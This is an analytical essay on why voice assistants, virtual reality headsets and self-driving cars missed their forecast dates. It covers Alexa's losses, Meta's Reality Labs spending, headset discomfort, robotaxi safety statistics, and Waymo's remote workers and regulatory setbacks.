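### Why the assistants stayed with timers and music

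Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) treats this as the point when speech technology became mainstream. Amazon followed in 2014 with the Echo, a cheap loudspeaker that people operate by talking to an assistant called Alexa. Many millions of people bought one but used it for very little. A writer for Fortune (2022) described a household that used its Echo only to play music, set timers and announce parcels.

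Better recognition could not fix this, because recognising the words was only the first step. The assistants of the 2010s then had to match a request to one of the actions their developers had prepared, such as setting a timer, and pick out the details, such as ten minutes. If no prepared action fitted, the assistant apologised or gave the wrong response. *Talking with Robots* (2019) describes a large gap between the formulaic exchanges these systems could handle and the flexible way people talk to each other. The assistants were brittle in the same way as expert systems, but relied on a list of commands instead of a list of rules. Owners could not see the list, so they presumably tried a few things, learned which ones worked and stuck to those.

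Timers and music also suit speech unusually well. The request is short, the speaker's hands may be busy, and a mistake is immediately obvious and harmless. Shopping suits it less well because most people want to see the products and compare prices, and a misheard order has to be returned. Amazon had priced the Echo at or below cost because it expected owners to spend money through it. More than half of them tried shopping by voice, but former employees said it never brought in meaningful revenue.

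*Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation by Dana Mattioli reprinted by Kanebridge News, shows the cost of this mistake. Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That figure, often quoted as the loss on Alexa, also covers Kindle readers, television sticks and video doorbells. The Kindle and the doorbells made money, so the other products together must have lost more than $25 billion, though nobody outside Amazon can say how much of that came from the Echo.

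Amazon's internal accounting made the losses easier to tolerate. Each product team could claim credit for what customers later spent elsewhere at Amazon, and two teams could claim the same spending. If a customer bought an Echo and a television stick and then subscribed to Prime, both teams could count part of the subscription. A former senior employee said, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer."

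By 2024 there were more than 500 million Alexa-enabled devices in the world, and many people used voice control for a few household tasks, such as setting timers. But Amazon had wrongly assumed that people who talked to a speaker every day would go on to do most other things by voice.

### Assistants built on language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removed the need for a list of prepared requests. A model can interpret a request that no developer anticipated, respond with a clarifying question and use what the speaker said earlier in the conversation. An assistant built on such a model still needs software connections to book a table or turn off a light, but users no longer have to find the exact wording it recognizes.

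Amazon rebuilt Alexa along these lines as Alexa+. By October 2026 it was free to all Prime members on Echo devices, tablets, a phone app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). That month Amazon (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa, talking to it two to three times as much as before and asking it to do more complex things. Amazon was describing its own product and did not break down the requests, so much of the increase could have come from simple ones such as setting timers.

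Alexa+ opened in Japan in late October 2026. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a report of the launch event, gives Amazon's totals for the older assistant. Japanese customers had exchanged words with it nearly 30 billion times in three years, and in the latest year they had used it to play 520 million hours of music and to control household devices 2.6 billion times. An Amazon manager then demonstrated the new version by having it add a raincoat to a shopping basket and start booking a restaurant table for four. Customers had not taken up voice shopping on the Echo. Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month in Japan after an early trial period, but Prime members will pay nothing extra, so its popularity will not show whether people think it is worth the price.

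Speech recognition is now widely used, and in 2026 it is hard to buy a phone without it. A very large number of people also converse with assistants, although there is little public evidence on how much they rely on them for more than small tasks. Speech has not become the main way of operating a computer. In the 2021 survey, the median date was 2050 both for most interaction with computers to be by speech and gesture and for most text to be dictated. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted the first for 2019 and the second for 2009. The survey was done before the current assistants came out, and the next one is due in 2027.

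Deep learning and, later, language models account for most of this progress. Older statistical techniques had improved for decades without making speech attractive to most people. Deep learning made speech recognition quicker than typing on a phone, and language models later brought a similar improvement in understanding requests. A forecaster in 2009 who judged from the previous twelve years that the predicted dates would keep slipping would have been wrong within about five years, though someone who had been expecting an imminent breakthrough ever since Harpy would have been wrong for more than thirty.

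## Why has virtual reality been about to succeed since the 1990s?

Speech recognition came late mainly because it made too many mistakes. Early virtual reality headsets had serious faults too, but engineers had fixed the worst of them by about 2020, and most people still did not want one.

The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described the first headset of the modern kind in 1968. Two small cathode-ray tubes, one for each eye, showed a glowing wire-frame object, such as a cube. A mechanical arm hanging from the ceiling measured the position of the wearer's head, and a computer redrew the object whenever the head moved, so the wearer could walk around it. Sutherland noticed that this redrawing added more to the illusion than giving each eye its own picture. Every later headset has relied on redrawing the image as the head moves, and doing so caused much of the technical trouble.

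### The promises and the sales

The first commercial wave came around 1990. VPL Research, a Californian company whose founder Jaron Lanier popularised the term "virtual reality", sold a headset called the EyePhone for more than $9,000, and the graphics computers that drove it cost far more. A British company, later called Virtuality, began putting headsets into arcades in 1991, where people paid a few dollars for a few minutes of play. VPL went bankrupt in the early 1990s and Virtuality became insolvent in 1997.

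In 1995 Nintendo released the Virtual Boy for home use at $180. Nintendo had planned to sell three million, but it sold about 770,000 and gave up on it within a year. Its failure is weak evidence about virtual reality, though, because the device sat on a table, showed everything in red and did not track the player's head.

Smartphones revived the idea by making small, sharp screens and motion sensors cheap. In 2012 the start-up Oculus asked the public for $250,000 to develop a headset and received $2.4 million. Facebook agreed to buy the company for $2 billion in 2014, two years before it had a consumer product on sale. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2016 that virtual and augmented reality together would be an $80 billion market by 2025. (Augmented reality adds computer images to the wearer's view of the real world.)

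In a 2016 interview, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared virtual reality with smartphones, which he said had taken about ten years to reach a billion units. In 2017 he announced that the company wanted a billion people in virtual reality, without giving a date. By 2021 he had renamed the company Meta and predicted that the "metaverse", a network of shared virtual spaces, would reach a billion people within the next decade. If the smartphone comparison pointed to about 2026, the 2021 prediction put the date about five years later, though the two forecasts were not for quite the same thing.

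In 2020 Meta released the Quest 2, a $299 headset that needed no separate computer. By early 2023 Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quests across all models, according to an internal talk reported by The Verge. Apple released the Vision Pro, a much sharper headset, in February 2024 for $3,499. The research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 of them that year. By September 2026 staff at some Apple shops felt lucky to sell one a month, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *消息称苹果Vision Pro市场遇冷* (2026).

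### What it cost Meta, and the retreat in 2026

Reality Labs is the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses. Its results, from Meta's filings, are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| January to September 2026 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

Revenue at Meta's Reality Labs was flat for five years while its annual loss nearly doubled. In 2026 the division has lost about ten dollars for every dollar it took in. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the total loss from late 2020 to the end of June 2026 at nearly $88 billion, and third-quarter losses bring that to about $92 billion. The losses in Meta's filings, which go back to 2019, add up to about $101 billion.

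Some of that money went to smart glasses and long-term research on augmented reality, and Meta does not publish how much went to each. But headsets were the division's main product for most of those years, and its revenue never came close to covering its costs.

In January 2026 Meta dismissed about 1,500 people from Reality Labs, roughly a tenth of the division, and closed three of its game studios. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company said in October it would move investment from Reality Labs to AI. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in virtual reality, according to *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (Output Lag, 2026). The company expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

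Market researchers agree that headset sales are falling, but not on how fast. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* reports that the research firm Omdia counted 1.9 million headsets and display glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, down 38.7% from a year earlier. Glasses rose from about a tenth of the total to a quarter, so headset shipments must have fallen by about half, from 2.8 million to 1.4 million. At the sales rate 凤凰网 gives, Apple sells that many iPhones in two days.

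Other firms found a smaller drop. Second-quarter figures in IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) imply a fall of about 23% for headsets, and Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports 18%. These firms estimate shipments and classify devices differently, so the size of the slump is uncertain.

Higher prices were specific to 2026 and probably explain only a small part of the slump. Memory chips became expensive, and Meta raised its headset prices in April, but Counterpoint Research found a 17% fall in the first quarter, before Meta's increase.

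Shipments of smart glasses are growing instead. They reached 3.5 million in the second quarter, 35% more than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Many of these are ordinary-looking glasses with a camera, speakers and an AI assistant. They do not surround the wearer with a computer-generated scene, so their success does not fulfil the promise of virtual reality.

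Apple's plans for the Vision Pro are unclear. PYMNTS's *Apple to Scrap Vision Pro Successor and Focus on Smart Glasses* (2026) reported in June that Apple had dropped a successor to the headset. In September, AppleInsider's *Apple's smart glasses predicted for 2027, upgraded Apple Vision Pro 2028* (2026) relayed a forecast that a new headset would come in 2028. That month, 58 years after Sutherland's headset, Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, said the Vision Pro had a bright future but was in its very earliest days, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Vision Pro has a bright future says Apple CEO Ternus* (2026).

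### What headsets do to the body

One explanation is that headsets are unpleasant to wear. When the wearer turns, the system takes time to measure the movement, work out and draw the new view, and light the screen, while the head keeps turning. The picture is therefore out of place by the speed of the head multiplied by the delay. People easily turn their heads at 100 degrees a second, so a delay of 20 milliseconds puts the picture 2 degrees out, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. A delay of a tenth of a second, which was common in the early 1990s, puts it 10 degrees out. A scene that should stay still then seems to slide about whenever the wearer looks around, which can make people ill.

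Engineers reduced the delay between a head movement and the updated picture with faster sensors and screens, and used software to hide much of what remained. The software predicts where the head will be when the picture appears. The prediction is almost exact when the head turns at a steady speed. If the head is speeding up by 1,000 degrees per second every second, a prediction that assumes a steady speed is off by only about 0.2 degrees after 20 milliseconds (half the acceleration times the square of the delay). Just before the screen lights up, the software shifts the finished picture to match the latest measurement. The main consumer headsets of 2016 used both techniques, and few users noticed any lag.

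Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that headsets can make the eyes point at one distance and focus at another. When people look at something near, their eyes turn inward to point at it, which is called convergence, and the lens in each eye changes shape to focus on it. In ordinary life the eyes converge and focus at the same distance, and the brain links the two responses. A headset's lenses make the screen appear at a fixed distance, typically one to two metres. If a virtual cup seems to be 30 centimetres away, the eyes have to converge at 30 centimetres but focus at, say, 1.5 metres.

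Opticians measure focus in dioptres, which are one divided by the distance in metres. The cup is at 3.3 dioptres and the screen at 0.7, a mismatch of about 2.7. A common rule of thumb is that a mismatch of more than about half a dioptre becomes tiring. In this headset, that would apply to anything closer than about 85 centimetres, including everything a person holds. In 2008, David Hoffman and colleagues at Berkeley built a display that could match the two distances. Viewers using it saw depth more quickly and accurately and got less tired. Laboratories have since built headsets that adjust their focus, but no major consumer headset does.

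Motion sickness also has a cause that faster hardware cannot remove. When a player pushes a thumbstick to walk down a virtual corridor, the eyes see movement but the inner ear senses that the body is still. In 2017 Justin Munafo and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported two experiments, each with 36 people who played an Oculus game for up to 15 minutes. In the first, players guided a ball through a maze by moving their heads, and 22% reported motion sickness. In the second, they explored a building with a hand-held controller, and 56% did, including 78% of the women and 33% of the men. The experiments used different games and people, so the controller may not explain the whole gap. They also used a development model of the headset, and later ones are better. But a product that makes even a fifth of its users feel sick within 15 minutes is hard to sell as an everyday computer.

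### Few users and few programs

The other explanation is that people had too little to do in a headset and too little reason to do it there rather than elsewhere. Developers wait to write programs until many people own a device, and people wait to buy the device until it has programs they want.

A studio that spends $10 million on a game and sells it for $30, of which the online store keeps 30%, needs about 476,000 buyers to break even. With 20 million Quests sold, that is one owner in 42, or one in 21 if half the headsets are unused. The same game on the Vision Pro would have lost money even if everyone who bought that headset in 2024 had also bought the game. Miller (2026), in *Why Apple Vision Pro never took off like Meta's VR headsets*, blames the Vision Pro's failure on its price and its near-absence of programs.

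A company with enough money can try to break the deadlock by selling headsets cheaply and paying for programs itself. Meta did this for years, buying game studios, building its own virtual social world and keeping the entry price near $300. Its headsets reached millions of homes, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that more than half of Quests were no longer in use six months after purchase. In the 2023 talk, a Meta executive told staff that the most recent Christmas buyers were less enthusiastic than earlier ones.

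The headsets had to compete mostly with flat screens. A television lets a family watch together, and a monitor lets its user see the keyboard, drink coffee and notice somebody at the door. A headset has a clear advantage only when it matters that the scene surrounds the viewer, and that matters little for email, spreadsheets, news and most films. AT&T's Picturephone had a similar problem, since it had to be much better than the telephone people already had.

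### Was it the headset or the demand?

The history since 2016 is the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. Crude or very expensive equipment is enough to explain the early failures. But by 2023 Meta's Quest 3 cost $499, tracked the head without external equipment and showed each eye more than three times as many pixels as the 2016 Oculus headset. Meta released a $299 model in 2024. The old obstacles had mostly gone, yet Meta's Reality Labs division had no more revenue in 2025 than in 2021. Surveys through 2025 put headset ownership at around 2% even among players on the PC game store Steam, who ought to be among the most likely buyers.

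Virtual reality seems to have struggled mainly because too few people wanted it. Discomfort was part of the reason, but people put up with a fair amount of discomfort for something they find useful. Early mobile phones were heavy and expensive, and their batteries ran down quickly, but people who needed them bought them anyway. Weak demand is less obviously a danger for AI agents, since businesses already pay for them.

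One possible explanation is that no headset is yet both comfortable and cheap. The Quest 3 weighs about 515 grams and still makes the eyes converge at one distance while focusing at another, and the sharpest headset cost seven times as much. People who abandoned a Quest after six months may have been tired of wearing it rather than bored with its content.

In a 2022 study by Verena Biener and colleagues in Germany, sixteen people worked eight hours a day for five days in a Quest 2 headset, and for another week did the same at an ordinary desk. In the headset they rated their workload 35% higher, their frustration 42% higher and their eye strain 48% higher, and felt 16% less productive. Two other participants dropped out on the first day with symptoms including migraine and nausea. Those who stayed seemed to get somewhat more used to it as the week went on. The researchers deliberately copied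 an ordinary desk in the headset instead of designing the best possible virtual office, so the study measured the burden of wearing a headset without much of the potential benefit. It is good evidence that discomfort rules out a full working day, but it does not explain why people had so little interest in using a headset for an hour in the evening.

Meta's next device should test the comfort argument more directly. Meta (2026) promises virtual reality glasses that people can comfortably wear for hours. Horaczek (2026) explains in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* that Meta got the weight down to about 100 grams by moving the processor, battery and storage into a unit that clips to a pocket. The glasses go on sale in spring 2027 at $1,299.99, so poor sales could still be due to the price. The number of buyers still using them after six months would be more informative.

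According to IDC, shipments of the category that includes display glasses rose by 80% in a year. These glasses are light, which supports the comfort argument, and most of them plug into a phone or computer and show its picture as a large floating screen. This suggests that their buyers are willing to wear a screen on their faces but mostly want to see flat images on it.

### Where headsets did take hold

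Virtual reality is dependable for some purposes, such as training. In 2018 Walmart ordered about 17,000 headsets to train shop staff, who could practise for holiday-sale crowds without a shop full of customers. In 2021 Europe's aviation regulator approved a helicopter simulator that uses a headset for pilot training. The real situations are dangerous, rare or expensive to stage, and the sessions are short enough that discomfort matters less. The employer also chooses the program and buys the headsets for it, so neither has to be popular first. Counterpoint Research found that demand from businesses and governments was holding up in 2026 while consumer demand fell.

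Successful VR games tend to work within the body's limits. In Beat Saber, players stand in one place and cut flying blocks in time to music, so what they see agrees with what their inner ears sense. By 2021 the Quest version alone had earned more than $100 million. Gorilla Tag, in which players move by swinging their arms, passed $100 million in 2024. These are good results for a game, but Meta's headset division loses about that much every two days.

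## Why did self-driving cars miss their dates, and where do they stand now?

Demand was a problem for virtual reality but not for self-driving cars. Anyone who has sat in traffic or grown too old to drive can see why a self-driving car would be useful. General Motors was already showing the public a model of a future with such cars at the 1939 New York World's Fair.

Self-driving cars began to work in the 1980s. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and it steered itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995 a saloon car from his laboratory drove from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, at one point covering 158 kilometres without help from its driver.

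The next push came from DARPA, which had paid for Harpy under an earlier name. In 2004 it offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got a little over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 six teams completed a race through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired engineers from the leading teams, and in 2010 it disclosed that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads in California, with a person ready to take over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo let the general public in part of the Phoenix area hail cars with nobody at the wheel, 33 years after Dickmanns's van and 13 years after the mock-town race.

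Those 13 years surprised many people who had watched the races. In Crooked Timber's *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), a former optimist recalled that the desert trials had convinced him that computing had transformed transport, but they had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also admitted to some wishful thinking, since he was approaching 75 and had never much liked driving.

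### What the forecasters expected

Jameson Wetmore, who studies the history of technology, said in 2016 that at every point in the previous 50 years somebody had predicted self-driving cars were 20 years away. By then most forecasters expected them sooner. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues collected 67 dated forecasts from 43 research articles and government reports on American roads. Excluding the older schemes for automated highways, the median forecast put self-driving cars six years away.

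They separately gathered company forecasts from press coverage of the main firms, but did not try to find them all. The median company forecast was four years. No forecast of mass deployment, from companies or anyone else, had come true by September 2022. Of the 36 company forecasts, the researchers marked 23 as missed, and almost all of the other 13 were not yet due.

| Made in | Company | Forecast | Position when the date came |
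| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Google | Self-driving cars on sale before 2017 | Still testing |
| 2016 | Tesla | Driverless cars on sale in 2018 | Selling driver assistance that a person must supervise |
| 2017 | Cruise (owned by General Motors) | Launch at scale in cities by 2019 | Still testing; opened to the public in 2022 |
| 2017 | Ford and Argo AI | Robotaxis in production in 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI in 2022 |
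| 2017 | Tesla | Full autonomy in 2019 | As in 2018 |
| 2019 | Tesla | Driverless taxi service in 2020 | As in 2018 |
| 2021 | Tesla | Driverless technology ready by the end of the year | As in 2018 |

Over five years, Tesla pushed back its date for self-driving cars by three years, and the date was never more than about two years away. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, spoke of a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted this and offered to eat them all if it happened, and Brooks agreed to join him.

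Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2014 that the cars would be so common by 2019 that his son would never need a driving licence. By 2019 he was running another self-driving company, Aurora, and expected only hundreds or perhaps thousands of the cars on the road by 2024. Waymo had about 700 that year, so his second forecast was roughly right.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people in the industry in 2021, 2023 and 2025. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that the dates they forecast slipped by two to three years between 2021 and 2023, at least as fast as time passed. *Where to next* reports that the dates slipped by another one to two years between 2023 and 2025, so the industry probably got a little closer to its own forecast.

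McKinsey's page on the 2023 survey gives 2030 as the date for large-scale robotaxis. Its page on the 2025 survey also gives 2030, but describes this as a slip from 2029. If the older page is correct, the date did not move between the two surveys.

The industry also became less hopeful about automating the cars people own. Engineers grade automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road, and at level 3 the driver can sometimes look away. At level 4 the car needs no driver in the places and conditions its maker has chosen, and at level 5 it can go anywhere a person could drive. In 2023, 52% of McKinsey's respondents expected the mass market for private cars to move to level 3 or above. In 2025, 39% did, and 49% expected the market to still centre on improved versions of level 2 in 2035.

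### Bets on the date

Company forecasts are poor evidence of what informed people believed, because companies were also raising money and recruiting staff. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen of these bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. People who worked on self-driving cars told him that even a 50% chance seemed crazy.

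Christiano had put the chance at 60%, and he lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. He later thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%. His new median for reaching ten of the 50 largest American cities was about two and a half years, or the beginning of 2026. Waymo was operating in at least 13 American areas by November 2026, so this forecast was probably right to within a year.

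Timothy B. Lee had taken the sceptical side much earlier, in a bet with his friend Ryan Avent, who believed his baby daughter would never have to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) set out the terms. Lee would win $500 unless, on the girl's 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be generally available, and nobody could help guide it, in the car or "over the air".

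Lee expected the step from prototype to product to take longer than people thought, because ordinary customers are careless and a failure could kill them. He also expected carmakers to fear lawsuits and regulators to fear blame. He thought legal changes would begin only after the cars were as safe as human drivers, so the legal delay would add to the technical one.

The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that he had won, since no company was selling that journey. He was less accurate about regulators than about the date. He guessed that an authoritarian Asian state such as China or Singapore would be first, but it was Arizona, and by July 2022 all but seven American states had passed a law or issued an order on self-driving cars.

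Another bet is still open. Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes a $10,000 charity bet between the programmer Jeff Atwood and John Carmack, a former chief technology officer of Oculus. Carmack wins if level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 2030. A robotaxi limited to a mapped area would not count.

### Rare cases and mistakes that nobody can undo

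Most driving is easy, so the demonstrations came early. The hard part is handling rare cases, such as a mattress on the road, a police officer waving cars through a red light, or a road crew that has moved its cones since the morning.

An example with invented numbers shows why unusual situations take so long to deal with. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. The car will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year for an ordinary driver. After 10 million miles, a test fleet will have had about 1,000 such encounters but seen fewer than a tenth of the kinds. After 100 million miles it will have seen about 63% of them, and more than a third of its unusual encounters will still be of a new kind. XCON had the same trouble with customers' orders. The problem is easier for real cars in one way, because software that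 has learned to handle one set of roadworks can handle many others, but harder in another, because streets keep changing.

A driving program must also get nearly everything right the first time. Someone dictating a letter can correct a misheard word, and Digital's technical editor could check XCON's diagrams before assembly, but a car in traffic has only a second or so to correct a mistake, and a collision can't be undone. In the mid-2010s, about 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so if each mile counts as one attempt, human drivers avoided a death with nearly eight nines of reliability. XCON managed between one and two nines on its orders. Karpathy, who led Tesla's programme, thinks each extra nine takes about as much work as the last, though Christiano thinks driving depends on reliability far more than most jobs do.

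Stopping is not always safe for a car whose software cannot interpret a scene. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as its designers intended after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators a video of the collision without mentioning the dragging. General Motors halted the service within weeks and closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Until then Cruise had been Waymo's main American rival, and it could probably have survived the accident if it had been open about what happened.

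### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Even a company with a safe car has trouble proving that it is safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they were safer than human drivers. Schneier reprints their summary in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

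Their smallest figure, about 275 million miles, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a self-driving car is as dangerous as a human driver, with deaths occurring at random at a rate *r* of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The chance of covering *m* miles without a death is then *e*^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the car is safer, a company needs to cover enough miles without a death that this chance falls to 5%. This requires *rm* to equal the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it.

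Ten years after the RAND paper, Waymo has nearly reached that distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to company figures in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

But the calculation only works if no one dies in those miles, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. Other drivers appear to have caused both, but the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Human drivers at the 2016 rate would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too close to two to prove a difference.

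The national death rate includes fast rural roads where Waymo does not operate, so the fair comparison for a city taxi is probably a lower rate. Showing that Waymo beats a lower rate would take more miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so no single version has driven anything like 271 million miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to tell whether the cars reduce them. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a gap far too large to be chance. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's figure for serious crashes.

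Waymo made these comparisons itself, and the results depend heavily on which human drivers it chose. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, released its own comparison in July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

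Waymo's cars probably crash and injure people considerably less often than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The size of the difference is uncertain, and nobody yet has data from enough miles to say the same about deaths.

### The position in late 2026

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Robotaxis in China were giving more than 250,000 a week, according to McKinsey's page on its 2025 survey. Waymo planned to start in London in 2026, and Uber and Lyft were preparing to try out cars from the Chinese company Baidu there.

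Driverless taxis are now a dependable product for passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco, but they are a long way from wide use. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so together they cover Waymo's 271 million miles in about 45 minutes. In 2018 Waymo made a deal that allowed it to buy 62,000 minivans. Its fleet has since passed 3,000 cars, about a twentieth of that number.

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways later than on city streets. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get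 past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country, its second halt of the year.

Waymo's pause in freeway operations affected five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 areas where Waymo operates, and Potter counts 15, perhaps because they treat neighbouring cities differently. At the end of the month Carscoops reported, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that the company did not yet have a fix for one of the two faults.

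A driver may go months without meeting a confusing freeway construction closure, but a fleet of thousands of robotaxis will meet one every day. Waymo's average safety record did not stop the regulator from acting on a particular kind of mistake, one that most human drivers would not make. The regulator could reasonably ask what would happen if a car drove into a construction crew at freeway speed.

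Tesla is much further behind. When it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, only invited people could ride, many of them well-known fans of the company. Fortune (2025) reported that gamblers on a prediction market had bet that Tesla would open the service to everyone in the city that month, and that one who had paid about $50,000 stood to lose 86% of it. In January 2026, according to Evans (2026), Tesla was running 30 to 40 cars in Austin with a person in each, ready to take over, and was starting to test cars without one. In California, it was telling regulators that its cars were driver-assistance vehicles and that the rules for autonomous vehicles should not apply.

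Amazon's Zoox carries passengers without a driver. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) ranked it a very distant second to Waymo and thought that no other American company mattered. He wrote that if both failed, the American self-driving effort would stop.

### The people behind the driverless cars

Waymo's cars have human backup. When a situation is unclear, the software can send pictures from the car's cameras to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path. Others go to the cars in person. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

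On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions, and at some of them enough cars collected to block the road. Waymo explained three days later that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes sends staff a request to confirm before the car goes ahead. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

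Human backup is cheap because cars normally get stuck at different times. If 1,000 cars each need half a minute of help every two hours, five people can handle them. If a power outage makes each car need that help every five minutes, the company immediately needs 100 people. An earthquake would be worse, since it could also knock out the phone network that the cars and workers depend on.

Brooks uses the episode to argue that the industry has not delivered what it promised. "Self-driving" originally meant a car, usually a family's own, that could take people where they wanted without a driver on board or anyone controlling it remotely. It now means a taxi service in certain cities that depends on remote staff, gig workers and, after the power cut, more training for police and firefighters. An ordinary taxi doesn't need this support because it has a driver, who can do things like close the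 door. Brooks expects that whether the business ever makes a profit will depend on how often people have to intervene.

Passengers might reply that the car they ordered came with no driver in it. The remote workers do not steer, and there are few of them. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *Waymo reveals it has 70 remote workers managing over 3,000 automated vehicles*, which is one worker for about 43 cars. If the 70 are only the people on duty at one time, the total remote staff is several times larger, but a taxi company that kept 3,000 cars on the road would also need several times 3,000 drivers. The post calls it ridiculous that people still take the remote staff as proof that humans are really driving the cars.

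Both sides are right about different promises. Waymo has removed nearly all the driving labour from a taxi ride, but it has not produced the car that Avent expected his daughter to grow up with. Even a Waymo that could get to Philadelphia might have broken Lee's ban on help "over the air."

Waymo responded to the power cut by sending its cars information about outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and ask for help less often. It had added the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was small. Brooks suspects that the company is solving its staffing problem by removing a safety feature. Waymo considers the checks right for an early service but no longer suited to one of this size.

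## What did the four delays have in common?

No single cause explains all four delays. Robotaxis came late mainly because they keep encountering situations on the street that their designers did not expect, while headsets have stalled mainly because few people want to wear one.

The table shows grades for eight possible causes. "Strong" means the technology would probably have arrived years earlier without the cause, except in the last row, where it means forecasters with nothing to gain would probably have named noticeably later dates. "Weak" means the cause played some part, and "absent" means it played little or none. The grades are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by one step.

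| Cause | Expert systems | Speech interfaces | Virtual reality | Self-driving cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare cases | Strong | Strong | Absent | Strong |
| Errors that are costly or cannot be undone | Weak | Strong | Absent | Strong |
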